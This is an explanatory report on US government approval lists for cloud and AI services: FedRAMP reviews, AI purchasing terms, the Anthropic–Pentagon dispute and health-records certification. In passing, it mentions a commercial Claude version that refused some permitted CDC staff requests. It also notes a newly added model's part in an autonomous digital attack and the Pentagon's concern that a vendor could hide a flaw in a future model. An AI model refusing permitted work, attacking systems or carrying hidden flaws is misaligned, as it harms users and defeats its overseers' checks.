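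Other agencies can then read the same documents and issue their own authorizations without repeating the tests. According to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of 'top-tier' services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025), the 2022 law directs agencies to lean toward accepting a service that already has an authorization, though they may ask for more. Being on the list therefore makes it much easier to sell to federal agencies but doesn't guarantee sales.

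After approval, vendors on the traditional route send agencies monthly vulnerability scan results and updates on repairs, and an assessor returns every year. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies had fully carried out this monitoring for only three. Most of the agencies had a monitoring plan but did not always review the vendors' reports. Eight systems are too few to describe the whole government, but an unread report does little to raise p, a vendor's chance of being caught and delisted.

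### What the list cost vendors, and what they built

GAO asked 13 vendors how much they had spent pursuing FedRAMP authorization. Eight gave estimates, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The figures are hard to compare because the vendors counted different things. One company's $367,000 covered only the assessor, while a small business's $3 million also covered staff, contractors and infrastructure upgrades. At a profit margin of 20%, the small business would need $15 million in federal sales to recover that sum. Sponsoring agencies also spent money on authorizations, and the Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that it spent about $380,000 on each of the 27 services it sponsored.

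Three of the vendors included the cost of upgrading their systems to meet the requirements. This is direct evidence that the list changed how companies built their products, and such evidence was rarely available for the Student Privacy Pledge.

The process was also slow. FedRAMP (2025) described a programme "in crisis" in late 2024, when the final stage alone took more than a year, and sometimes nearly two. A new company that managed to find a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years. In 13 years, the programme had authorized only a little more than 350 services.

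Even so, agencies came to rely on the list. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) counted 390 agency authorizations in June 2017 and 926 in July 2019. By April 2023 there were 1,478 for about 300 services, an average of roughly five agencies per service. Agencies were reusing security reviews at least some of the time, as the program's founders intended.

Many vendors met the requirements by building a separate edition for government. FedRAMP wrote that nearly every service it authorized in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years was a government-focused product, and that such editions were less effective, lower in quality and more expensive than the commercial versions. The managers who wrote this were replacing the old system and had reason to criticize it, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had also complained that agencies struggled to get current software.

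The rule on changes was a large part of the reason vendors made separate government editions. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) explains that vendors had to ask the government's permission before making significant improvements to an authorized service. The trade group put the wait at four to 12 months. If a company sold one product to everyone, a federal review could delay a new feature for its commercial customers too. With a separate edition, the company could keep improving the commercial product while changes to the government version awaited approval.

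Separate government and commercial editions limit the kind of spillover that Simcoe and Toffel found for green buildings, because a company can put the costly safeguards into the government edition alone. Some of what its engineers learn will probably reach the commercial edition too, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

### Agencies that bought outside the list

In 2011, OMB required agencies to use FedRAMP for cloud services, except for private systems inside federal buildings. In 2019, 15 of the 24 agencies GAO surveyed said they did not always use it. One used 90 unauthorized services, and the other 14 used a total of 157.

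In GAO's 2024 report, nine agencies were still using unauthorized services, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP. Fourteen said they used only authorized ones. Officials at two agencies said some services met a specific need or had been in use since before FedRAMP existed. GAO blamed OMB for failing to monitor agencies properly, a problem it first raised in 2019. The counts rely on agencies' own reports, so the number using unauthorized services could be higher. As long as agencies can buy outside the list without consequences, V, the sales a vendor would lose by being off the list, is smaller than the whole federal market.

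### The authorization of Microsoft's GCC High

FedRAMP can also struggle to turn down a vendor that agencies already depend on. In March 2026 ProPublica published an investigation of Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. It drew on internal memos, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

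The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an outside assessor reviewed it. When the package reached FedRAMP that April, the staff asked for diagrams showing where data were encrypted as they moved between servers. Reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this information. Microsoft took months to answer, and the paper it sent left out the details. The reviewers narrowed their request to the email program and still did not get what they needed. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended the process and told Microsoft it would have to start again.

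By then the product was hard to reject, because agencies could use it during the review and it had spread through the government and the defence industry. Melinda Rogers, the Justice Department official who had approved it, sided with Microsoft at a meeting that December. Her department could not easily have stopped using it.

A new director restarted the review in 2024. His team finished reviewing only two of the many services in the package and found fundamental problems, including with how quickly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. The team concluded that it lacked confidence in assessing the system's security. FedRAMP authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024 anyway, with conditions and a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks. The team noted in its summary that a refusal would affect agencies already using the product.

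According to a former reviewer, two outside assessors that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, told FedRAMP privately that they could not get enough information for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged such private warnings because the vendor chooses and pays the assessor, so the assessor may not want to put bad news in an official report. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and stands by its assessment.

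Microsoft rejects the criticism. In *Built on Trust*, Microsoft vice president Lorimer (2026) called the reporting flawed. He said that the review was exhaustive, that long exchanges with reviewers are normal for a service of this size, and that the service also has continuous monitoring and annual audits. John Bergin, who dealt with FedRAMP for the company, told ProPublica that no standard existed for drawing the diagrams. The lack of a standard could explain the poor diagrams, but not the second team's findings, which didn't rely on them. When ProPublica read Bergin those findings, he called them "pretty damning". Microsoft says it never received the findings from FedRAMP.

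The reviewers found the gaps, but the threat of exclusion still failed here because FedRAMP was unlikely to act on them, which kept p low. A vendor that gets its product into wide use before the review ends is in much the same position as Google with the Los Angeles schools.

The Justice Department can also prosecute people who mislead the government about security, or sue companies for it. In December 2025 it announced charges against a former Accenture employee, alleging that she hid a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors and told others to do the same during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty, and Accenture, which is not charged, says it reported the matter itself. Outside testing is vulnerable to the kind of deception alleged here because assessors see only what the vendor shows them.

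### When an authorized service changes

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* describes a new approach in which vendors no longer need advance approval for most significant changes and agencies are expected to account for the risk. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) gives the current rules, which become compulsory in stages in 2026 and 2027. The vendor decides which type of change it is making.

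| Type of change | Example from the rules | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Normal fixes and improvements to code | Nothing; formal notices are discouraged |
| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that uses federal data in a new way, such as training on them | Notify agencies 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again afterwards |
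| Change of certification class | Moving from the low to the moderate level | Get a new assessment |

The rules cover adding an AI model but do not mention replacing one. Replacement seems to be at least an adaptive change, because the vendor has to add the new model before it can retire the old one. But the vendor first asks whether a change is significant at all. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, a page on the older process, uses a federal definition under which a change is significant if it is likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. A new model that runs on the same servers and handles data in the same way may not have that effect. The vendor could also call the replacement a normal improvement, which would put it in the first row of the table.

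Suppose a benefits office uses a chatbot that tells staff to check with a supervisor when a rule is unclear. The vendor replaces the model with one that gives a confident answer instead. The product's name, certificate and data storage stay the same. If the vendor treats the replacement as adaptive, the office could learn of it two weeks later. The notice must include a summary of the impact on customers and any new security risks, but the vendor doesn't have to test whether the answers have got worse. If the vendor treats the change as routine, the office gets no notice. The rules also don't entitle the office to stay on the old model.

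OpenAI's government service shows how quickly models can be added under an existing approval. When the company announced a new FedRAMP authorization in April 2026, the most powerful model in the service was GPT-5.5. In August, Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that agencies could now use the newer GPT-5.6 models through the same authorized product. One of those models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack weeks before. Under the current rules, a vendor that adds a model this way would normally only have to notify agencies afterwards. The type of notice depends on what happens to federal data, not on evidence of how the model behaves, such as its part in an attack.

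Dropping advance permission lets vendors fix security flaws sooner and gives them less reason to build a separate government edition, so improvements made for the government are more likely to reach their other customers. FedRAMP can still require advance approval from a vendor under a formal plan to correct its failings.

### FedRAMP 20x

The new rules on changes are part of a wider redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025. The traditional process relies on long written descriptions of a vendor's security. Under 20x, vendors provide evidence for a set of Key Security Indicators, which measure results, and software does as much of the checking as possible. For example, a traditional application might contain a paragraph stating that administrators must use multi-factor authentication, while an automated check could count the administrator accounts without it each day.

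According to FedRAMP, a vendor in the first pilot also had to keep its evidence in an online repository that agencies could ask to see. The repository held the application, notices of changes and reports of security incidents.

The redesign also removed the need for a sponsoring agency. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) presents this as a way to speed up AI adoption. Vendors had told GAO that sponsors were hard to find, which is understandable because sponsorship can cost an agency hundreds of thousands of dollars.

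FedRAMP tested the approach in pilots and opened it to vendors generally in June 2026 (*Propelling Change*, 2026). A month earlier, it had renamed its authorizations "certifications" and replaced the impact levels with lettered classes. Class A is a new entry level, and Classes B, C and D correspond to the old low, moderate and high levels.

Since July, product pages in the FedRAMP marketplace have shown a history of each certification and whether the vendor is under a corrective plan, according to its log of changes (FedRAMP, 2026). The pages can also mark a product as certified but "in remediation", which warns new buyers while letting agencies keep using it. This gives FedRAMP a penalty short of removal, which would have been useful with GCC High. Since November, the pages have also listed the outside services a product depends on and whether each has its own certification. That could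 help agencies buying AI tools built on another company's model.

### The AI fast track

In August 2025 FedRAMP began giving priority to chatbots for federal employees, after an urgent request from the Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council, which brings together agencies' technology heads. FedRAMP (2025) published five criteria, all of which a service had to meet. One way to see what they cover is to consider a chatbot that wrongly tells a caseworker that a disabled veteran has missed the deadline for a claim.

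The first criterion is a set of features that large organisations expect: a single login for all of an employee's programs, automatic creation and removal of accounts, permissions based on role, and real-time analytics. The analytics might show how many caseworkers used the chatbot, but the criterion does not cover whether its answers were right.

The second criterion requires the vendor to guarantee that model information from training on a customer's data won't leave the customer's environment without permission. This would help protect the veteran's records, but it is looser than the training ban in the teachers' unions' standard because the vendor may train on federal data as long as the results stay with the agency.

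The third criterion is demand, either from at least five of the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act or through a specific recommendation from the CIO Council. Of the five, this comes closest to a judgement of quality, since agencies presumably ask for tools that their staff find useful. But staff may like a fast, fluent chatbot and not notice that it gets deadlines wrong.

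The last two criteria require that the service be available through GSA's general purchasing schedule and be able to meet the 20x security requirements within two months of joining the fast track. The chatbot that gave the wrong deadline could meet all five criteria.

FedRAMP's job is security, and each agency decides how to use a product. The government has addressed model behaviour separately, in its purchasing terms. In August 2025, GSA launched USAi, a platform where agencies can compare models from different vendors at no initial cost. An agency could use it to ask each model 200 questions about claims deadlines and count the errors. FedRAMP does not require such a test before listing a service.

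Buyers may read more into the certificate than it covers, as Edelman argued they do with website privacy seals. When Perplexity, an AI search company, received its certification in 2026, it described this as a step in its commitment to giving public servants "accurate" technology, although the certification criteria do not measure accuracy.

FedRAMP could probably add a simple test of chatbot behaviour without many new procedures. Every quarter, it already tests the inboxes that vendors keep for urgent security messages. It could send every listed chatbot the same unpublished set of questions in the same way and publish the error rates. Agreeing on the questions and on who should write them would be harder.

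### Which AI services got through

ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, joined the fast track on 2 September 2025 and was due to get its low-level authorization by early November, but it missed that date. In December, FedRAMP (2025) reported that three AI services had met the criteria and were likely to finish in January 2026. A government shutdown from October to mid-November may explain part of the delay, but the process would have taken longer than two months even without it.

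FedRAMP assessed these services itself, which it had never done before. This removed the conflict of interest that arises when a vendor pays the firm that tests it. It also created a milder one, because the White House was pressing FedRAMP to bring AI into government quickly while it was testing the products.

OpenAI (2026) announced a moderate-level authorization on 27 April 2026 for ChatGPT Enterprise and the platform that agencies can use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. The company said it would keep adding features through change notifications.

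Perplexity received the first full certification at the moderate level under the final 20x rules. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that, at the start of November, ChatGPT had a Class C certification from the pilot and Google's Gemini for Government had a pilot Class B. Anthropic was among the companies behind nearly 100 products that had begun the process. Since October the marketplace has distinguished pilot certifications from full ones, so an agency can see that ChatGPT was certified before the current rules took effect.

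### Does faster approval mean weaker checks?

The case for faster authorization is partly that it would increase competition. Stephen Ehikian, then GSA's deputy administrator, said in GSA's announcement of the fast track that 20x removed obstacles that had kept innovative companies out of government. The old process could take two or three years and cost up to several million dollars, which favours companies like Microsoft that can spread the cost over billions in sales. But the fast track does less for newcomers, since a company that agencies have never heard of is unlikely to have five of them asking for its product. GSA also warned that the focus on AI would delay FedRAMP's other projects.

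FedRAMP has become faster. GSA (2025) reported that an authorization took about five weeks in August 2025. FedRAMP approved 131 services by the traditional route in the 2025 fiscal year, up from an average of about 27 a year before that. It did this partly by assigning nearly all its staff to the backlog and partly by changing the purpose of the final review. Reviewers now make sure that agencies have the information they need to judge risk, rather than trying to eliminate all of it.

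Former staff told ProPublica that the programme had become little more than a rubber stamp. About two dozen employees remained after the Trump administration's cuts, with an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. GSA replied that FedRAMP had strengthened its oversight, and that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to inform the agencies that decide. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the White House's 2024 policy on FedRAMP, thinks the public expects more of it. ProPublica returned to the story in April 2026, presenting it as a warning about the government's rush to adopt AI and arguing that Microsoft had worn down an office that lacked the resources to resist.

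GSA's division of labour would make sense if agencies had the staff to do their part. GAO found that agencies fully monitored only three of eight systems, which suggests that many do not. When FedRAMP leaves a judgement to an agency and the agency relies on FedRAMP's reputation, nobody may make that judgement.

A slow review isn't necessarily a strict one. The review of GCC High took nearly five years and ended in an approval that the reviewers' own findings did not support. The delay also gave the product time to spread. Refusing it in 2020 would have affected one department and perhaps a few other early users, but by 2024 a refusal would have disrupted agencies across the government. Automated evidence could also be more thorough than a written description, if the indicators measure the right things. EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026) reports that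 from January 2027 vendors must include every indicator in a yearly independent assessment.

The disagreement is therefore about whether FedRAMP will refuse or suspend a popular service when the evidence is bad. Doing so would be easier with several approved chatbots, because staff could move from ChatGPT to Gemini or Perplexity within days for tasks such as drafting and research. But an agency that has built its case-management system around one company's model would need months to change, and its officials would have the same reasons to defend the vendor that the Justice Department had with Microsoft.

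## US federal purchasing terms for AI models, 2025 and 2026

On 5 August 2025 the General Services Administration added OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to the Multiple Award Schedule, the federal government's general catalogue of commercial products at pre-negotiated prices. Over the next seven months, the White House and the Defense Department used contract terms to address how models answer and what the government may do with them, neither of which FedRAMP's security review covers. The terms on government use led to a long court fight with Anthropic.

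### The August 2025 listings

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025) explains that the schedule's terms are already set, so agencies can avoid the months they would ordinarily spend negotiating their own terms for an AI product. The listing also opened the products to state and local governments, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*.

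GSA officials said they had vetted the three systems for performance and security, but they did not disclose the contract terms, according to CDO Magazine's *US Adds OpenAI, Google, Anthropic to Approved Federal AI Vendor List* (2025). In its announcement, GSA named no test, score or minimum standard, and said it was focusing on models that prioritise "truthfulness, accuracy, transparency, and freedom from ideological bias". The government did not tell agencies how to check for freedom from ideological bias until four months later.

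The listings also came before the AI companies had their own FedRAMP accreditation. FedScoop reported that the companies were selling to agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms while they waited for it.

### The order on "woke AI"

The demand that models be free from bias came from an executive order that President Trump had signed 13 days earlier, on 23 July 2025. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), sets two principles for the large language models that agencies buy.

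The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool and bars its developer from deliberately building partisan judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

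If an official asks a chatbot whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs, the first principle requires the chatbot to report that the evidence is mixed. The second bars the developer from secretly instructing the chatbot to favour one side, though the official could still ask for a one-sided speech. A developer could perhaps keep a slanted instruction if it showed the instruction to users, so the neutrality rule is partly about disclosure.

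Both principles concern model behaviour, and they apply to the general-purpose products that the teachers' unions' standard leaves out. Truthfulness is easier to test, because a tester can count errors. To test neutrality, a tester can ask a model for the best case for higher tariffs, then for the best case for lower ones, and compare the answers. People will disagree about which pairs of questions are fair and who should grade the answers.

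### What vendors have to show

The White House budget office (OMB) turned the principles into instructions for agencies on 11 December 2025. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers any language model that an agency buys, except for national security systems, where it only encourages agencies to apply the principles. New solicitations must include the principles as contract terms. Agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they extend a contract. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

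Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

1. An acceptable use policy, which states what customers may and may not do with the model.
2. A model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, known risks and test scores.
3. Guides for users.
4. A way for users to complain about answers, for which a general inbox is enough.

A large AI developer has probably published most of this already, so c, its cost of complying, is close to zero. An agency may also ask for material such as the hidden instructions that steer the model, the kinds of output its filters block, the results of the vendor's bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government. A buyer would learn far more from these answers than from most of the fact sheets that cities collect. But agencies don't have to ask, and the memo sets no pass mark. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting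 vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. In practice, an agency reads the vendor's account of its own model, which is close to self-certification.

The penalty is heavier than in most of the earlier cases. Agencies should write the terms so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. According to CBCF's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a critical summary by an advocacy foundation, the vendor gets a reasonable period to fix the problem, and if the contract is then terminated, it pays the cost of removing its system. But a vendor can keep its contract by correcting whatever answers users report. A caseworker may spot a wrong date, but a political slant may show up only across hundreds of conversations, and each user sees only their own.

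A footnote in the memo suggests that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components to a model after purchase. The memo does not require a new test.

It is hard to establish whether the order has led any vendor to change a model, because vendors give their documents to agencies and the memo doesn't require them to publish changes to a model or its instructions. A vendor could comply by adding a few lines to its model's instructions for government users, which outsiders wouldn't see, or could decide that its model already met the principles.

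### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's demand

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, instead wanted a vendor to remove restrictions. The fullest account of the early dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude received FedRAMP authorization at the high level in June 2025. In July the department's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's contract terms let the military use Claude for tasks such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare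 and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the department asked the model.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department wanted to put Anthropic's Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

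In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he also cited reliability, since the model might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and argued that the law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Amodei told the department that the proposals "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave".

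The department replied that it decides how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier cannot have a veto. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February, Amodei publicly declined, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

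### How the government removed Claude

On 27 February, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Defense Department. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, his ban would have stopped an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude to answer its civilian customers' emails.

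GSA announced its support for the president and suspended all Anthropic models on its USAi platform. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies cancelled or blocked Claude within days. On 3 March Hegseth signed a determination that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, and the company received the notice the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days, and from the lists and marketplaces through which it buys technology.

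The measures against Anthropic were in effect a barred list with one company on it, and they were far more powerful than the approved lists in schools. The $200 million agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, which is at least 20 times what it would have lost if the department had simply stopped buying. Most of the difference came from the pressure on other customers. More than a hundred of them contacted Anthropic with worries, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

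By the inequality p × V > c, Anthropic should have given in, because the threat was explicit, the potential loss was enormous, and deleting two contract clauses needs no engineering. But the inequality describes a vendor that cares only about money, and Anthropic said that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Refusing may also have helped the company commercially. Government lawyers pointed to reports of its revenue growth in the spring, but the court gave these little weight because an injunction was protecting Anthropic by then.

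The department's bargaining did have some effect, since Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions before the talks failed.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

| Law the department used | Court | Ruling in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on suppliers to the military's national security systems | Federal district court, San Francisco | 27 August: unlawful, as were the wider bans that Trump and Hegseth had posted |
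| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled on the whole case in August. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing. The department had to show a risk that an "adversary" would sabotage or subvert its systems. The department's case rested on a four-page memo in which Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

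The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot alter a Claude model or switch it off once the department and its cloud providers have installed it. They test each new model before approving it. To update an installed model, they must replace it with a newer version that has gone through the same tests. The department therefore already had a fixed version and a test before each change, protections that schools and most civilian offices lack.

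In court, the department narrowed its argument to the worry that Anthropic might build a hidden flaw into a future model before delivery. The concern is reasonable because testing can miss such a flaw, but it applies to every AI developer, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found this hard to believe because Hegseth had also threatened to treat the company as essential to national security, and Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say "we are very close here" on a contract. By April the White House was discussing ways to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new cybersecurity model.

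The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, weighing what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the dangers of managing military purchasing during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at oral argument in May, Judges Katsas and Rao suggested that the technology's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust could be enough to justify the designation. Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work".

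The D.C. Circuit issued its final opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on 25 September. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the law covers, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority considered it the secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of new technology. Judge Henderson, who at the hearing had called the department's decision a spectacular overreach, dissented.

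The upheld designation restricts the use of Claude by the military and by its contractors on Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It does not apply to civilian agencies. The August ruling bars those agencies from carrying out the president's order, so they can buy Claude again or lawfully choose a competitor.

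Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that the majority's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, with no need to show hostility or bad motive. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. As of 20 November, the court had not announced a decision. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) considered a rehearing likely because the full court has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

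### May a buyer set its own terms?

The government's supporters see this as an ordinary dispute between a customer and a supplier. A city that buys a lorry does not expect the manufacturer to decide which streets it may use. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful military uses.

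The best evidence for this worry is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He alleges that Anthropic's leaders said the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits, which no commander would want to do during an attack. Anthropic's openly stated objections also gave the department some reason to trust it less than a rival that had none, especially since neither side can fully inspect what a model has learned.

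Nobody in the case disputed the core of this argument. Lin wrote in March that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

The other reading is that the government used its buying power to punish a company for a safety limit. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms normally buys elsewhere without forbidding its other suppliers to deal with that company. The measures covered agencies with no military role, and the department had accepted the same two limits for about two years while praising the product. Trade associations told the court that their members feared being treated the same way without any prior findings. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about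 AI's dangers.

The evidence supports both readings, each for a different part of what the government did. Ending the contract and choosing a vendor with no such limits would have been normal purchasing, even if the department was wrong about autonomous weapons. The ban on contractors' unrelated business went well beyond normal purchasing, and no court has upheld it. The surviving exclusion falls in between because it binds contractors, but only in their work for the Pentagon.

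A lawful refusal to buy can still discourage safety limits. If a department will contract only with vendors that allow every lawful use, vendors that keep restrictions lose its business, which gives them a reason to drop those restrictions. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told staff in an internal memo that the deal's safety terms were "safety theater", though Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so.

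### Who decides what counts as safe

In the earlier cases, stricter requirements were mostly treated as safer, and the main objection was cost. The federal cases show that a list's owner can also write requirements that reduce safety. Under the "woke AI" order, a trustworthy model is truthful and neutral. Hegseth considered a vendor's restriction a danger to troops, while Anthropic considered it dangerous to use Claude for something it could not do reliably.

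The two disputed limits also raise different questions. Whether a model can identify targets reliably enough to fire without a person's approval is partly a technical question. A vendor knows a lot about its model's failures, and independent tests could settle much of the disagreement. How closely a government may watch its own citizens is a matter for legislators and courts, and Anthropic has no special authority there. It argued that legislators had not caught up, but a contract clause is a weak substitute for a law because the customer can replace the vendor.

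Whether an answer is safe also depends on who is asking. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some staff requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to allow uses that fit its mission. A refusal that protects the public from an anonymous user may stop a disease specialist from working, so a single behaviour standard for all public buyers would probably fail for some of them.

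Political control makes the criteria less stable. Claude had passed the department's security vetting with its limits in place, and the department then changed its policy. A vendor may spend money to meet one administration's idea of safety, and the next may ignore that work or count it against the company. A school district could face the same problem on a smaller scale after a board election.

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's approach amounts to licensing in practice.

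An independent body could write a list's criteria, but somebody would still have to choose the body's members, and independence from politicians doesn't remove every conflict of interest, as the teachers' unions' reliance on vendors' money shows. Procedure is easier to improve. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued, and Lin concluded that the company could readily have cleared up the department's misunderstanding of how Claude works. If the people running a list told a vendor what it was accused of and waited for an answer before removing it, they would catch errors like that one, whoever wrote the criteria.

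## Certified records software and AI note-takers in hospitals

Since 2011, long before federal agencies wrote terms for AI models, the US government has paid hospitals and doctors to use patient records software that an independent tester has certified. AI tools that listen to a consultation and write the notes are a newer product. England's National Health Service (NHS) keeps a registry of them that relies on suppliers' own declarations.

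### Federal money and the certified list

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which clinicians keep patients' histories, order tests and prescribe drugs. In 2009 Congress set up a programme of what Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017), a law firm's note, calls "financial carrots and sticks" to move doctors and hospitals off paper. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* describes how a product and its buyer qualified:

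1. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted criteria for EHR software.
2. A vendor attested that its product met the criteria, and the product had to pass testing by an accredited independent body.
3. A hospital or doctor adopted the certified product and met further requirements on using it, known as "meaningful use".
4. HHS paid the hospital or doctor.

The payments went to buyers but also put pressure on vendors, because a hospital that chose uncertified software gave up the payment. Vendors could still sell uncertified products, and the government still calls the programme voluntary, but in practice V, the sales that depend on being listed, was most of the market. Goodwin, another law firm, put the total payments at more than $30 billion by 2017. From 2015, hospitals in the part of the programme run through Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, also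 faced penalties for not meeting the requirements.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs HHS's certification programme, tracks adoption in *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records*.

| Year | Hospitals | Office-based physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% | 17% |
| 2011 | 28% | 34% |
| 2021 | 96% | 78% |
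| 2024 | more than 99% | 91% |

The early figures count any EHR and the later ones count only certified products, so they are not exactly comparable. Adoption was also rising before the payments began, and some hospitals would have bought the software anyway. But growth in hospital adoption sped up from three or four percentage points a year between 2008 and 2010 to 12 points in 2011. AJMC's *EHR adoption in US hospitals progresses but challenges persist* reports a study by Julia Adler-Milstein and colleagues, who found that the share of hospitals with at least a basic EHR rose from 59% in 2013 to 75% in 2014, just before the penalties started. They concluded that the payments and the threat of penalties had worked, although small and rural hospitals lagged behind. By 2024 that gap had nearly closed, according to Healthcare Innovation.

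No other list in the earlier cases moved buyers on this scale, and none of them decided whether the buyer received federal money.

### eClinicalWorks and the 16 drug codes

eClinicalWorks was one of the country's largest EHR vendors, and its software had passed certification. According to the government's complaint, it passed one part of the test by cheating.

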